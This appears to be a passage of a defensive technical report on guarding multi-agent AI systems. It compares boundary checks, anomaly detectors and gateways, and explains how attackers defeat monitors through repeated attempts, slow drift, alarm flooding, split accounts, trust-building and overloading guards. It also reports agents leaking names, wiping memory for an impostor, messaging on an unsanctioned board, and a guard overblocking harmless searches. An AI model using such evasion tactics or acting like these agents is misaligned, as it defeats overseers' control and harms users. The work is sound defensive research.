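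The charters may have made these results better than a typical company would get. An AI coding assistant wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, which were separate from the test cases. For AgentLeak, a program filled in a new charter for each case from the scenario's own list of permitted and forbidden data. A company with vague or outdated rules would not have such a list.

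MAS-Guard also assumes that the orchestration layer, the software that carries messages between agents and starts their tasks, is trustworthy and lets the guard intercept every event. It can inspect what goes into and comes out of a third-party agent, but not what happens inside. The results do not apply to an attacker who controls the orchestration layer or bypasses it. They also do not show how MAS-Guard compares with an anomaly detector, because MAS-Guard's developers cite GUARDIAN but did not include it among the eight other defences they tested.

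### Why an instruction is not a boundary check

A simpler defence is to tell the agents the rules. In *CoSec*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in 208 scenarios. In each, an agent represents a user in one or more groups, such as a health support group and a workplace, and keeps its memory and files between conversations. Attackers try to make the agent reveal protected information to people who have no right to it. They pressure it directly, plant instructions in documents, put false permissions in its memory, or combine steps that each look harmless. In 96 of the scenarios, a group changes before the attack, for example because a member leaves or two groups merge.

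At the start of the conversation, the researchers told the agent to respect group boundaries, distrust unauthorised requests and complete tasks without revealing protected details. They tested this instruction on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes. The number of scenarios with a privacy violation fell from 172 (82.69%) to 122 (58.65%) in OpenClaw and stayed at 200 (96.15%) in Hermes. With the instruction, agents in both harnesses completed slightly more of the harmless tasks.

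In the logs, the instruction failed in two ways. In OpenClaw, an agent could refuse to write protected information to a shared file but include some of that information in its refusal. In Hermes, early refusals could weaken when the attacker kept asking.

The model processes an instruction in its prompt together with the attacker's text, and may follow either. If it writes a secret into a shared file, nothing blocks the write. A boundary check runs outside the model, so it can refuse repeated requests by applying the same rule each time.

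A boundary check can also look up current permissions, which would help with many of the failures that followed a change in a group. Chen and colleagues classified 795 such failures across 13 combinations of harness and model. Of these, 29.9% came from agents continuing an earlier task after the boundary had changed, and another 19.4% came from agents acting on withdrawn permissions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reminders cannot replace an authorisation check before information is written, shared or passed to a tool. They did not test such a check, but their scoring method suggests that one would be hard to build. Two people reviewed 192 runs by hand. Code that searched the agents' output for protected information raised no false alarms but found only a third of the violations. A language model found 94.5% of them and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the clean runs. The scoring software had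 the list of protected facts and permitted recipients, which a live guard would also need.

The MAS-Guard tests also included defences that consist only of prompt text. One of them, Delimiter, encloses outside text in markers and tells the model to treat it as data. On ASB, it cut attack success from 44.6% to 15.2% with GPT-5.6-Terra, but only from 70.8% to 57.4% with Grok-4.3. It barely changed the results on AgentLeak with either model. Such instructions add little overhead and sometimes help a lot, but an operator cannot assume they will work as well with another model, harness or type of attack.

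### Models investigate, code decides

A detector and a boundary guard can also work in sequence. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) uses language models to investigate alarms on a company network and ordinary code to decide whether to act on a model's conclusion. When a sensor raises an alarm, the model can make a limited number of read-only queries to the network's records. It must then report, in a fixed format, whether it confirms the attack and what to block.

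Code accepts the report only if it contains every required field and requests an action from a list the defenders wrote in advance. In the tests, the only action on the list was blocking a network connection point. An attacker who misled the model could therefore make it wrongly block a connection point, but not delete files or run commands.

The researchers ran 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network. In 13, the code accepted a block that limited the attack to one infected machine and no stolen files. In the other five, the attack ran to completion, with seven infected machines and four stolen files. In four of those five, the code rejected the model's final answer because it lacked the required report. In the fifth, the model submitted a valid report that did not confirm the attack.

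The strict format prevents a model from acting on confused output, but it can also leave a real attack unanswered. In one of the rejected trials, the model wrote eight reports during its investigation but didn't include one in its final answer. The code ignored the earlier reports because the model might have revised its conclusion. Results also varied by model, with GPT-5.2 containing all six attacks it faced, Claude 3.5 Haiku five of six and GPT-4o mini two of six.

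The code cannot detect factual errors in a well-formed report. In one trial, an outside machine handled harmless monitoring traffic on port 9200 and the attacker's commands on port 8888. The model correctly chose port 8888, but a report naming port 9200 would have passed the same checks. Barbieri and colleagues also propose checking that the target appears in the records the model examined. They applied this check only after the trials, and it would not have caught the wrong port, because both ports appear in the records.

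Every block in the trials hit the attacker's own connection point. However, all 18 trials contained an attack, so they do not establish a false-positive rate for ordinary days, when the system might cut off a backup or an update service.

### What the checks cost in time

*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, International Conference on AI Research, 2025) compared central, distributed and hybrid control on 50 reading questions. One agent classified each question, another retrieved text and answered, and a third shortened the answer. The central version checked only the final answer. The distributed version checked each agent's output, and an agent that failed could try again. The hybrid version skipped checks when the system was confident in the text it had retrieved.

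| Measure | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 22.0 s | 102.4 s | 20.9 s |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The distributed version took almost five times as long as the central one because it ran more checks and repeated failed steps. It scored higher on transparency, which is how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools. The other differences are small for a test of only 50 questions. A language model assigned the quality scores, and the checks used some of the same scores as the final evaluation, so retrying partly favoured answers that would score well in that evaluation.

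Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee also state that distributed control is safer, handles failures better and suits larger systems, and that a failed central controller can stop the whole system. These claims are plausible, but the experiment included no attacks, no failures and no increase in the number of agents. Its distributed version checked quality after each agent but had no anomaly detection. The experiment measured how much time repeated checking adds, but did not test the safety of the three designs.

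Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the harm happens. The marketplace handles a message about every nine seconds on average, so a gateway that needs 340 ms for each could keep up even if it processed them one at a time. PocketAgents took 26 to 76 seconds from the first prompt to the block. A hijacked trader with a full token bucket could send 20 messages in that time. An investigation this long suits a slow intrusion better than a sale that takes effect at once.

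Delay can also grow with the number of agents. GAAT's developers measured a median delay of 62 ms with five agents and 131 ms with 50. The 50-agent test used simulated traffic and no language models, so it measured only the time taken to process records and apply policies. MAS-Guard's developers report a computing cost of about $14,000 for their main comparison, but they don't report the delay per message.

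### What the checks cost in usefulness

A guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so tests also need to measure how much ordinary work the agents still complete. The MAS-Guard tests did this on 1,850 harmless tasks. With GPT-5.6-Terra, some of the defences compared as follows:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.1% | 50.0% |
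| MAS-Guard | Local and system-level checks | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | Keeps outside text away from the model that plans | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | Marks outside text as data | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe | Judges requests and tool calls | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| AgentDoG | Judges the run so far | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| LlamaFirewall | Scans for attacks, unsafe code and departures from the task | 22.1% | 48.5% |

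MAS-Guard's loss of 1.6 points is within the margin of error, and its losses with the other two models were smaller. FIDES did better on attacks that depend on outside text reaching the planning model. It cut the attack success rate to 1.2% on ACIArena and to zero on AgentLeak, but it completed fewer harmless tasks overall. An operator who mainly fears leaks might accept that loss.

AgentDoG roughly halved the number of completed tasks. In one case, a user asked for the name of the Zodiac killer, an unidentified murderer. AgentDoG classified the agent's web search as unsafe and blocked it, and the agent returned no answer.

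In a multi-agent system, a wrong block can also spoil work that other agents do later. In one case, a user asked the agents to email a list of departments to the company's auditors. A later version of AgentDoG allowed the database query but blocked the internal message containing the result. The notification agent still sent the email, which told the auditors that the data was unavailable. A test that only counted sent emails would have recorded this as a success.

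If the false-positive rates from the online shop applied to the marketplace's 9,990 harmless messages a day, GAAT would act wrongly on about 90 of them, the gateway on about 180 and separate checks at each agent on about 420. GAAT produces fewer false positives partly because it can respond to borderline operations more mildly than by denying them. When its developers limited it to allowing or denying, it had to deny these operations, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9%.

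MAS-Guard's developers measured usefulness only on harmless tasks, so their figures don't measure how much legitimate work agents complete during an attack. In one ASB case, a user wanted a summary of recent advances in quantum computing, and an attacker had added an instruction to call a tool for stealing identities. MAS-Guard blocked the entire request, so the attack failed but the user got no summary. Delimiter's result counts equally as a failed attack, but its agent ignored the attacker's instruction and searched the research database, though it never wrote the summary.

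## How does each design fail under an adversary who keeps trying?

The MAS-Guard tests used a fixed set of prepared attacks. A real attacker can study each refusal, change the next attempt and keep trying until one works. The risk then depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds before the attacker gives up or loses access. An attacker can also choose the attacks that the guard is worst at stopping. With Grok-4.3, for example, the ACIArena attacks got past MAS-Guard about three times as often as attacks did overall.

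In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found a similar gap when they tested a language model that monitors agents for cyberattacks. At modest false-positive rates, the monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation. When they divided each attack among many accounts, the same monitor with the same instructions caught about 20%.

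### A hundred attempts at one check

Suppose the gateway's content check misses 1% of attempts to leak a client's lowest price. If *m* is the miss rate and every attempt has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

At a 1% miss rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A marketplace agent is allowed 200 messages a day, so a hijacked one could make 100 attempts in about half a day. If it used all 200, the chance would rise to 87%.

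| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 (a correct coded rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the check ten times more accurate means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

In practice, attempts are seldom independent, because a model usually classifies the same message the same way. Resending a blocked message therefore rarely helps. A miss rate of 1% may mean that one wording in a hundred nearly always passes and the rest almost never do. Finding that wording could still take about a hundred different attempts, but the attacker can then reuse it, including at every other gateway that runs the same model.

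Each refusal can also help the attacker improve the next attempt, especially if it includes a reason. The gateway could log the reason instead of returning it, but an honest trader would then find it harder to correct a mistake.

Links between attempts can also help the defender. Six people who could see the suspicion scores of Brown and colleagues' monitor attacked successive versions of it for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They kept reusing variants of earlier attacks, even when they changed user names, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. A longer record within a single conversation helped only at first.

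Repeated attempts do not weaken a correct deterministic rule. The quota check refuses an agent's 201st message no matter how many times the agent tries to send it. An attacker could in theory guess a signature, but the odds are too small for any feasible number of guesses to matter. Persistence helps only if the rule contains a mistake, such as a message format that the gateway and the buyer's software interpret differently. An attacker may fail for weeks before noticing the mistake, then succeed every time. An attacker can also do harm without breaking the rules, as the hijacked coffee agent does when it sells to an accomplice for a dollar a sack.

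A central guard cannot check traffic that bypasses it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

### Counting refusals

An attacker who needs a hundred attempts will usually get dozens of refusals. If the gateway suspends an agent at its third refusal, the attacker gets through only if one of the first three attempts passes. With a content check that misses 1% of attacks, this cuts the attacker's chance of success from 63% over a hundred attempts to 3%, even though the check is no more accurate.

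The rule would also suspend honest agents, because some of their messages are refused by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an agent that sends 100 harmless messages a day has about an 8% chance of at least three wrong refusals. In a marketplace of 100 such agents, the rule would suspend about eight every day.

Counting refusals over a shorter period protects honest agents, because mistaken refusals of their requests rarely fall close together. Agent Control Protocol, for example, counts refusals within ten minutes. But an attacker who makes two attempts every ten minutes never reaches the third refusal, and can complete a hundred attempts in a little over eight hours. A gateway could use both periods, pausing an agent briefly after three refusals in ten minutes and having a person review it after ten in a day. At the 1% rate, an honest agent would almost never reach ten in a day.

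Counting refusals works only if the attacker cannot easily start again under another identity, which depends on the cost of new keys.

### Refusals that nothing enforces

Some systems rely only on the agent's own model to refuse requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The agents had no restrictions on which tools they could use, so when a model refused a request, nothing outside the model enforced the refusal.

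One agent, Ash, had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered as insufficient. Ash offered to remove his name, showed him the document and deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files. It refused to show him its main memory file in full, but showed him what it had removed. It then offered to delete the main file, but withdrew the offer. Finally, it agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users.

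Shapira (2026) writes in a summary on the study's website that the agent, Ash, complied after at least twelve principled refusals. But in the detailed account by Shapira and colleagues, Ash made some concessions early and refused other demands later. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

Ash could not carry out what it announced because it had no way to filter incoming messages or stop its own processing. A boundary guard could have blocked the researcher's messages after the first announcement.

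Pressure did not overcome every refusal. The researcher offered forgiveness if Ash deleted its whole memory file, but Ash refused, even after another agent argued that losing its memory would not end its identity. Shapira reports that in a separate test it rejected every one of more than fourteen disguised instructions. So the number of attempts alone does not predict when a model will give in.

In another case, a researcher could edit a document that Ash treated as a source of rules. According to the web version of *Agents of Chaos*, Ash refused to follow harmful additions about half the time. The researcher then reworded them, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The formula for independent attempts would underestimate this attacker's chance of success because the attacker learned from each failure.

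Ash also lost track of earlier refusals. When a researcher posed as Ash's owner in a channel where Ash had already found that researcher suspicious, Ash noticed the false identity. In a new private channel, where Ash had no access to that history, it believed the researcher and wiped its memory files on the researcher's orders. Several other researchers had already tried and failed to impersonate the owner. A useful count of refusals therefore has to carry over between conversations and be tied to a verified identity.

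Two other agents, Doug and Mira, did share such information. Doug warned Mira after noticing that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to each of them separately, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. Nobody had told them to do this, so an operator could not count on it happening again.

These are case studies, so they don't show how often agents give in. The researchers describe their experiments as simple and caution that a failed attempt does not prove an attack is impossible.

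### Slow drift

An adversary can evade an anomaly detector by staying within the range it treats as normal. Suppose the coffee agent's daily average price has a mean of 210 dollars and a standard deviation of 5, and the detector raises an alarm when a day's average falls below 195, three standard deviations under the mean. If a hijacked agent starts selling forty sacks a day to an accomplice at an average of 205 dollars, the detector raises no alarm.

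That is a shift of one standard deviation, so a day's average has to fall by two more to cross the threshold. If prices are normally distributed, this happens on 2.3% of days, or about once in 44 days. By then, the client has lost about 8,800 dollars.

A cumulative sum is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small deviations over time. Each day, the detector works out how many standard deviations the price lies below the mean, *z*, and updates a running total:

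new total = max(0, old total + *z* − 0.5)

The 0.5 allows for ordinary variation. In normal trading, *z* averages zero, so the total tends to fall back to zero. After a shift of one deviation, the total grows by an average of 0.5 a day. If the alarm threshold is 5, the detector raises an alarm after about ten days, by which time the client has lost about 2,000 dollars.

The two tests compare as follows, assuming that each day's price varies independently around its mean:

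| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average days to an alarm, daily threshold of 3 | Average days to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 940 |
| 0.25 | 340 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

The cumulative sum catches small shifts much sooner than the daily test and raises fewer false alarms. The daily test is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, and running both adds little overhead.

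However, an agent can still steal more by stealing slowly. One that undercharges by a quarter of a deviation takes only 50 dollars a day from its client, but over about 140 days it takes 7,000 dollars, more than three times as much as the faster thief. Lowering the allowance would catch it sooner but increase false alarms.

### When the baseline moves too

These calculations assume that the mean of 210 dollars stays fixed. But many detectors keep updating their baseline, because prices, products and language models all change. Suppose the detector compares each day's price with the average of the previous 30 days, and the hijacked agent lowers its price by ten cents a day. The average falls too, about two weeks behind the price. The gap settles at about 1.55 dollars, or 0.3 standard deviations, and stays there however far the price falls. After 200 days, the agent is selling at 190 dollars,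 four standard deviations below where it started, but each day's price looks almost normal.

The cumulative sum helps less here, because an average gap of 0.3 is below its allowance of 0.5. It would eventually raise an alarm by chance, sooner than for an honest agent, but the growing loss would not make an alarm more likely.

With a fixed reference of 210 dollars, the gap would grow every day, and the cumulative sum would raise an alarm after about six weeks, when the price had fallen by roughly four dollars. But if a good harvest lowered the market price of coffee by 20 dollars, a fixed reference would also make every honest coffee trader look suspicious.

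The company could instead use the usual difference between an agent's price and the market price as a fixed baseline. A harvest would change both prices but not the difference between them. This works as long as the attacker does not control enough traders to move the market price. The company could also let the detector propose a new baseline but have a person compare it with the original before it takes effect, so that a series of small updates, each reasonable on its own, would show up as one large change.

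GUARDIAN retrains in every round on the agents it is checking. Zhou and colleagues did not test it against an agent that changes its behavior slowly to mislead the detector.

### Too many alarms

An attacker can also hide a violation among false alarms. The marketplace detector described earlier produces about 109 alarms a day, of which 9.5 on average are correct. Suppose the company's staff can examine 120 alarms a day. Five hijacked agents that each send 200 unusual but harmless messages can add 1,000 alarms. Staff who pick alarms at random will then examine about 11% of them and reach only about one of the day's true alarms.

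The detector works as well as before, but most of its correct verdicts have no effect. The company may also respond to the flood by raising the alarm threshold for every agent, which would let more violations through after the flood ended. If alarms lead to automatic penalties, an attacker may try to make honest agents set off alarms, with much the same result as false reports.

Staff could start by grouping alarms by agent, which would turn the thousand extra alarms into five cases. Five agents that suddenly account for 90% of all alarms deserve attention anyway. Grouping helps less if the attacker spreads the alarms over many identities. The company can also rank alarms by how much damage the flagged action could do, so that staff review a large sale before any number of odd greetings.

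Guards that refer decisions to people, as Agent Control Protocol and MAS-Guard do, have the same weakness. An attacker who triggers many referrals can create a backlog, or wear down the reviewer until they approve requests without reading them. Actions awaiting review stay blocked unless the system approves them after a time limit, whereas under anomaly detection they have already taken effect.

### Harm divided among accounts

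The hijacked coffee agent lowered its price by one standard deviation. If ten agents each lower theirs by a tenth of a standard deviation instead, their clients lose the same total, but no agent's record looks unusual.

Pooling the right records recovers only part of the signal. The ten small shifts add up to one deviation, but the random variation in ten independent records also grows, by a factor of √10. The pooled shift is therefore 1/√10, or about 0.32 deviations, and a cumulative sum would take about three months to catch it instead of ten days. If the company does not know which ten to pool and pools all 100 agents' records, the harmless records add more random variation, which reduces the shift to 0.1 deviations, and an alarm takes more than a year on average.

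A stateful monitor addresses this by storing weak signs of misuse from many accounts, grouping similar ones, and examining a group once enough evidence has built up. Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks that had been split into parts in simulated traffic, and compared such a monitor with one that judged each conversation separately. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so a caught attack could still have completed some of its steps.

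| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.3% |

The stateful monitor caught more attacks in both kinds of traffic, but its advantage came with more false alarms when harmful conversations were rarer. Catching 85% of attacks in the larger traffic meant interrupting 4.3% of harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues give an example with 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. At this setting, the monitor would interrupt about 1,170 of the harmless ones. Attacks are probably much rarer than that in ordinary use.

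The two-month exercise also exposed two weaknesses in the monitor. Changes in wording could scatter related requests across several groups and delay a review, and ambiguous examples stayed in memory long enough to cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. Some attackers tried to mislead the language model that reviews a group, and the monitor caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Brown and colleagues conclude that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still complete part of a task.

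### A good record and then a theft

Graduated sanctions treat a clean record as evidence of good intentions, and reputation systems also reward it with more influence, larger limits or fewer checks. An adversary can therefore behave well until it has enough trust to make one violation worthwhile.

A trader that is excluded loses its good record. If that record is worth 4,000 dollars in future business and the company detects half of all thefts, a trader that cares only about profit can expect to profit from any theft worth more than 2,000 dollars. If a good record also lets the trader place a 50,000-dollar order without review, the company's own policy creates the opportunity for such a theft.

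More evidence of good behaviour does not solve this, because an adversary chooses when to misbehave. After 1,000 honest sales, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence that a trader breaks the rules in fewer than 0.3% of sales, but only if the trader behaves the same way throughout. A trader that plans to steal in its 1,001st sale has the same record as one that will never steal.

The attacker may not even need to be patient, because hijacking an established agent also gives it the record that the agent earned honestly.

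Since an agent's first offence may be its only one, the company can limit the damage by capping what any agent can do in one action, whatever its record. A trader with a good record might get quicker service or a larger daily allowance of small orders, while every order above 2,000 dollars still goes to a person for approval. The trader could split a large theft into smaller orders, but that would give the cumulative sum and the sanctions ladder more than one event to act on.

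### Sudden and gradual failure

A central guard tends to fail suddenly and for everyone. It applies the same rules to every agent, so anyone who finds a flaw in a rule can use it through any of the marketplace's 100 traders. A detector tends to fail gradually and only in part. As harmless traffic grew in the tests by Brown and colleagues, the monitor caught fewer attacks or interrupted more harmless conversations, but it never stopped working altogether.

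There are exceptions on both sides:

| What fails | How the failure arrives | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A coded rule contains a flaw | At once, when an attacker finds it | Every agent behind the guard |
| Someone steals an agent's key | At once | That agent's client and trading partners |
| A content check misses 1% of leaks | One message at a time | One client at a time |
| An agent drifts below the alarm threshold | Slowly | That agent's client |
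| Staff raise the threshold during a flood of alarms | At once | Everyone who relies on the detector |
| A trusted agent commits one large theft | At once | Whoever deals with that agent |

Whether a failure affects everyone depends mostly on how much the agents share. A separate detector for each trader can fail for one trader alone, but if all the detectors use the same language model to interpret messages, an update to that model can make all their scores unreliable at once. A guard's content check can fail in a small way for months, as long as the attackers who get past it don't discover which wordings work or share what they know with each other.

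Sudden failures can be easier to repair than gradual ones. Once the company finds a flaw in a coded rule, it can correct the rule at the gateway and protect all 100 traders at once. If a detector has spent six months learning from a drifting agent, the company has to work out when the drift began, remove the affected records, and rebuild the baseline from the rest.

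## What happens when the guard itself fails?

So far, this report has assumed that the gateway works as its owners intended and that attackers try to get past it. But the gateway can also go down, run rules that someone has altered, repeat one mistake for every agent behind it, or have an operator who misuses their control of it. All 100 traders depend on the gateway, so any of these failures can affect all of them.

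### When the gateway is down

A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. The marketplace carries 3.65 million messages a year, so about 3,650 are sent during those hours. If the gateway fails open, these messages arrive unchecked, and at the usual rate about four of them break a rule. If it fails closed, none of them arrive until it works again, although nearly all are harmless.

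These figures are probably too low. A hijacked agent that notices the outage can resend everything the gateway refused earlier, with no quota to stop it. The five checks may also run on separate services. If each service works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once only 99.5% of the time, so at least one check is missing for about 44 hours a year.

Whether to fail open or closed depends on what an unchecked message could do and what a delay would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a message sent during the outage breaks a rule, *h* the harm it would do, and *d* the cost of delaying a message. Holding the traffic is better, roughly, when

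*ph* > *d*

If one message in a thousand gives away forty sacks of coffee, at a loss of $8,360, the expected loss from each unchecked message is $8.36. An offer should wait if the delay costs less than that. If an attacker caused the outage and one message in ten is now malicious, the expected loss rises to $836 per message, and most offers should wait.

Actions that nobody can undo are the clearest case for failing closed. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites irreversible harm as a reason to check actions before they run instead of filtering the results. But stopping everything can be dangerous, especially if the agent controls a machine. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a guard for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions whenever a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the checking software has an error. Under a separate policy, it allows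 a short list of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or asking a person for help.

The marketplace could divide its actions in a similar way:

| Action | While the gateway is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell goods or make a payment | Hold | The company may be unable to reverse it |
| Send free text to another trader | Hold | The buyer cannot forget a leaked price |
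| Read the public price list | Allow | The list contains no secrets |
| Withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted | Allow | It reduces what the agent can lose |
| Ask a person for help | Allow | Someone has to be able to respond to the outage |

If only the content model is down, the company could deliver offers without their free-text notes and hold the notes until the model is working again. The coded checks would still apply to every offer.

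An attacker can exploit either choice by overloading the guard. *Governed MCP* (2026), a guard built into an operating system's kernel to check agents' tool calls, denies a call if its checking model is unavailable. The model handles one check at a time, and each takes about 0.36 seconds. If the marketplace used such a model and all 100 traders sent 20 messages at once, the last message would wait 12 minutes. Attackers could block trade by flooding the guard with messages that break no content rules.

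Under a fail-open policy, the same flood would remove the protection. Nguyen and colleagues describe guards with a time limit, after which the system delivers the unchecked response. An attacker can then bypass the guard by slowing it down, without having to crash it.

### Failing open by accident

Many programs fail open, though their developers may never have chosen this. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the program calls a language model and acts on the reply. They first worked out, without looking at the code, which checks each place needed, and then compared these with the checks in the code. Language models did most of this analysis, and human reviewers checked every step.

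In the study, 30 of the 40 systems had at least one place where the program should have rejected an invalid reply but continued with a default. One example is an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The check uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the six possible paths through the check return "allow".

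Two later guards in the same program would block the call if a check reported an error, but they never receive the error because the first check turns it into an ordinary approval. A guard therefore has to report "the check did not run" separately from "the check found nothing wrong".

The study is better evidence that this fault is common than that it is often harmful. Weng and colleagues found 146 instances of it and judged 23 technically exploitable. The missing check would have interfered with the attack in only one of the 146 instances, and only partly. An operator can look for the fault by switching off the checking model in a test system and sending a message that should be refused.

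### When someone changes the rules

An attacker who can edit the gateway's policy could add a line exempting an accomplice's agent from every check, and the gateway would enforce that line as reliably as the others. Nguyen and colleagues list tampering with shared guardrail settings as a threat. A single change to those settings can weaken the protection of every agent that uses them. The entry comes from their threat analysis rather than from observed attacks.

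Central services have had both faulty updates and compromised code. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) explained that one of its tools scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The tool relies on a file of traits, or features. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and the company sends it to its whole network.

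A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which pushed the feature file for Cloudflare's bot-detection tool over its limit of 200 features. The tool normally used about 60. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed and returned errors. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked many genuine visitors. The main disruption lasted about three hours.

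The incident involved web traffic and not AI agents, but a central agent guard also sends its rules from one source to many places. Some of the lessons apply directly:

- A faulty update can come from the company's own systems, so a gateway should check new files from inside the company as strictly as files from outside. Cloudflare promised to do this afterwards.
- If a new policy file is invalid, the gateway can keep using the last one that worked. Cloudflare restored most traffic by sending out an earlier version of its file.
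- The people who repair the guard need a way in that does not depend on it. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used a service that had failed with the rest.
- Recovery can cause a second overload. Once the correct file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed the control panel again for nearly an hour.

The cause was also hard to identify. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack. About an hour before the main fix, they reduced the damage by routing some internal services around the failing software. An operator of an agent guard would be under the same pressure to open a bypass, but a bypass would end complete mediation. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that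 Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

A guard's own code can also be compromised. LiteLLM is widely used gateway software that connects applications to language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, a public index of Python software, on 24 March 2026. They contained code to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and send them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Schaumann reported on a public security mailing list the next day that the malicious code could also install a backdoor (*backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, 2026).

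LiteLLM's initial evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed the official release process and uploaded the files directly. LiteLLM believed that the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner its developers used to check their software, so a tool meant to protect the release process seems to have given the attacker a way into it.

The malicious code targeted credentials, and LiteLLM does not describe any change to customers' rules. But an attacker who steals a gateway's keys to the model providers can use those services without going through the gateway.

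### Signatures, stages and a second approval

Signing the policy file protects the rules on their way from the person who approves them to the gateway that applies them. The approver signs the file the same way agents sign their messages. If someone changes the file in transit, the gateway rejects it and keeps the old one.

The file also needs a version number, because an attacker could otherwise resend last year's laxer policy with its valid signature. The gateway should accept a file only if its number is higher than the current one. To return to an old policy in an emergency, the company has to sign that policy again under a new number.

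A signature shows who approved a file but not whether the file is correct. Cloudflare's own system generated the faulty file and so would probably have signed it too.

A staged release limits the damage from such mistakes by applying a new policy to a few agents first. Suppose the marketplace tries a policy on five of its 100 traders for an hour. They send about 21 messages, which is enough to show whether the gateway crashes or refuses everything. But those messages contain only 0.02 violations on average, so the trial would almost certainly not reveal that a policy lets violations through. To test for that, the company has to send its own violating messages and confirm that the gateway refuses them.

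Staging also has to cover every step. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, but each faulty file from the updated part went to the whole network. Cloudflare sent these files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. An agent guard needs fast updates for the same reason, so its operator might stage changes that loosen a rule but send urgent blocks to everyone at once. However, the outage shows that even an update meant to improve protection can stop legitimate traffic.

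Staged releases can also be attacked. Nguyen and colleagues describe an intruder who alters the reference that the health checks use, so that the first stage appears to succeed. The company should therefore keep the test results and the new policy under separate control.

With separate approval, the person who writes a change cannot release it alone. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over either person's account in a year, and the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. The benefit is much smaller if both people use the same login system or if the second approves whatever the first sends. Nguyen and colleagues also warn about requests that take effect automatically when nobody answers. If the time limit is two hours, an attacker can submit a change on Friday evening and have it running before anyone reads it on Monday, so unanswered requests should expire instead.

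These measures protect only the official route. In LiteLLM's case, the direct upload seems to have bypassed whatever checks that route contained. Complete mediation therefore matters for the guard's own updates as well as for the agents' messages. LiteLLM reports that users of its official packaged version were safe because it installs only exact, listed versions of other software. Companies that had fixed their own installation to an earlier version were also safe. Fixing versions this way, called pinning, also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions promptly.

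### The same mistake for every agent

A guard that is running with the right policy can still make the same mistake everywhere. The content check wrongly refuses about 100 messages a day, which is one per trader if the errors are spread evenly across the marketplace. But if the model wrongly refuses messages because of one trader's style, that trader could lose all 100 of its messages without changing the overall error rate.

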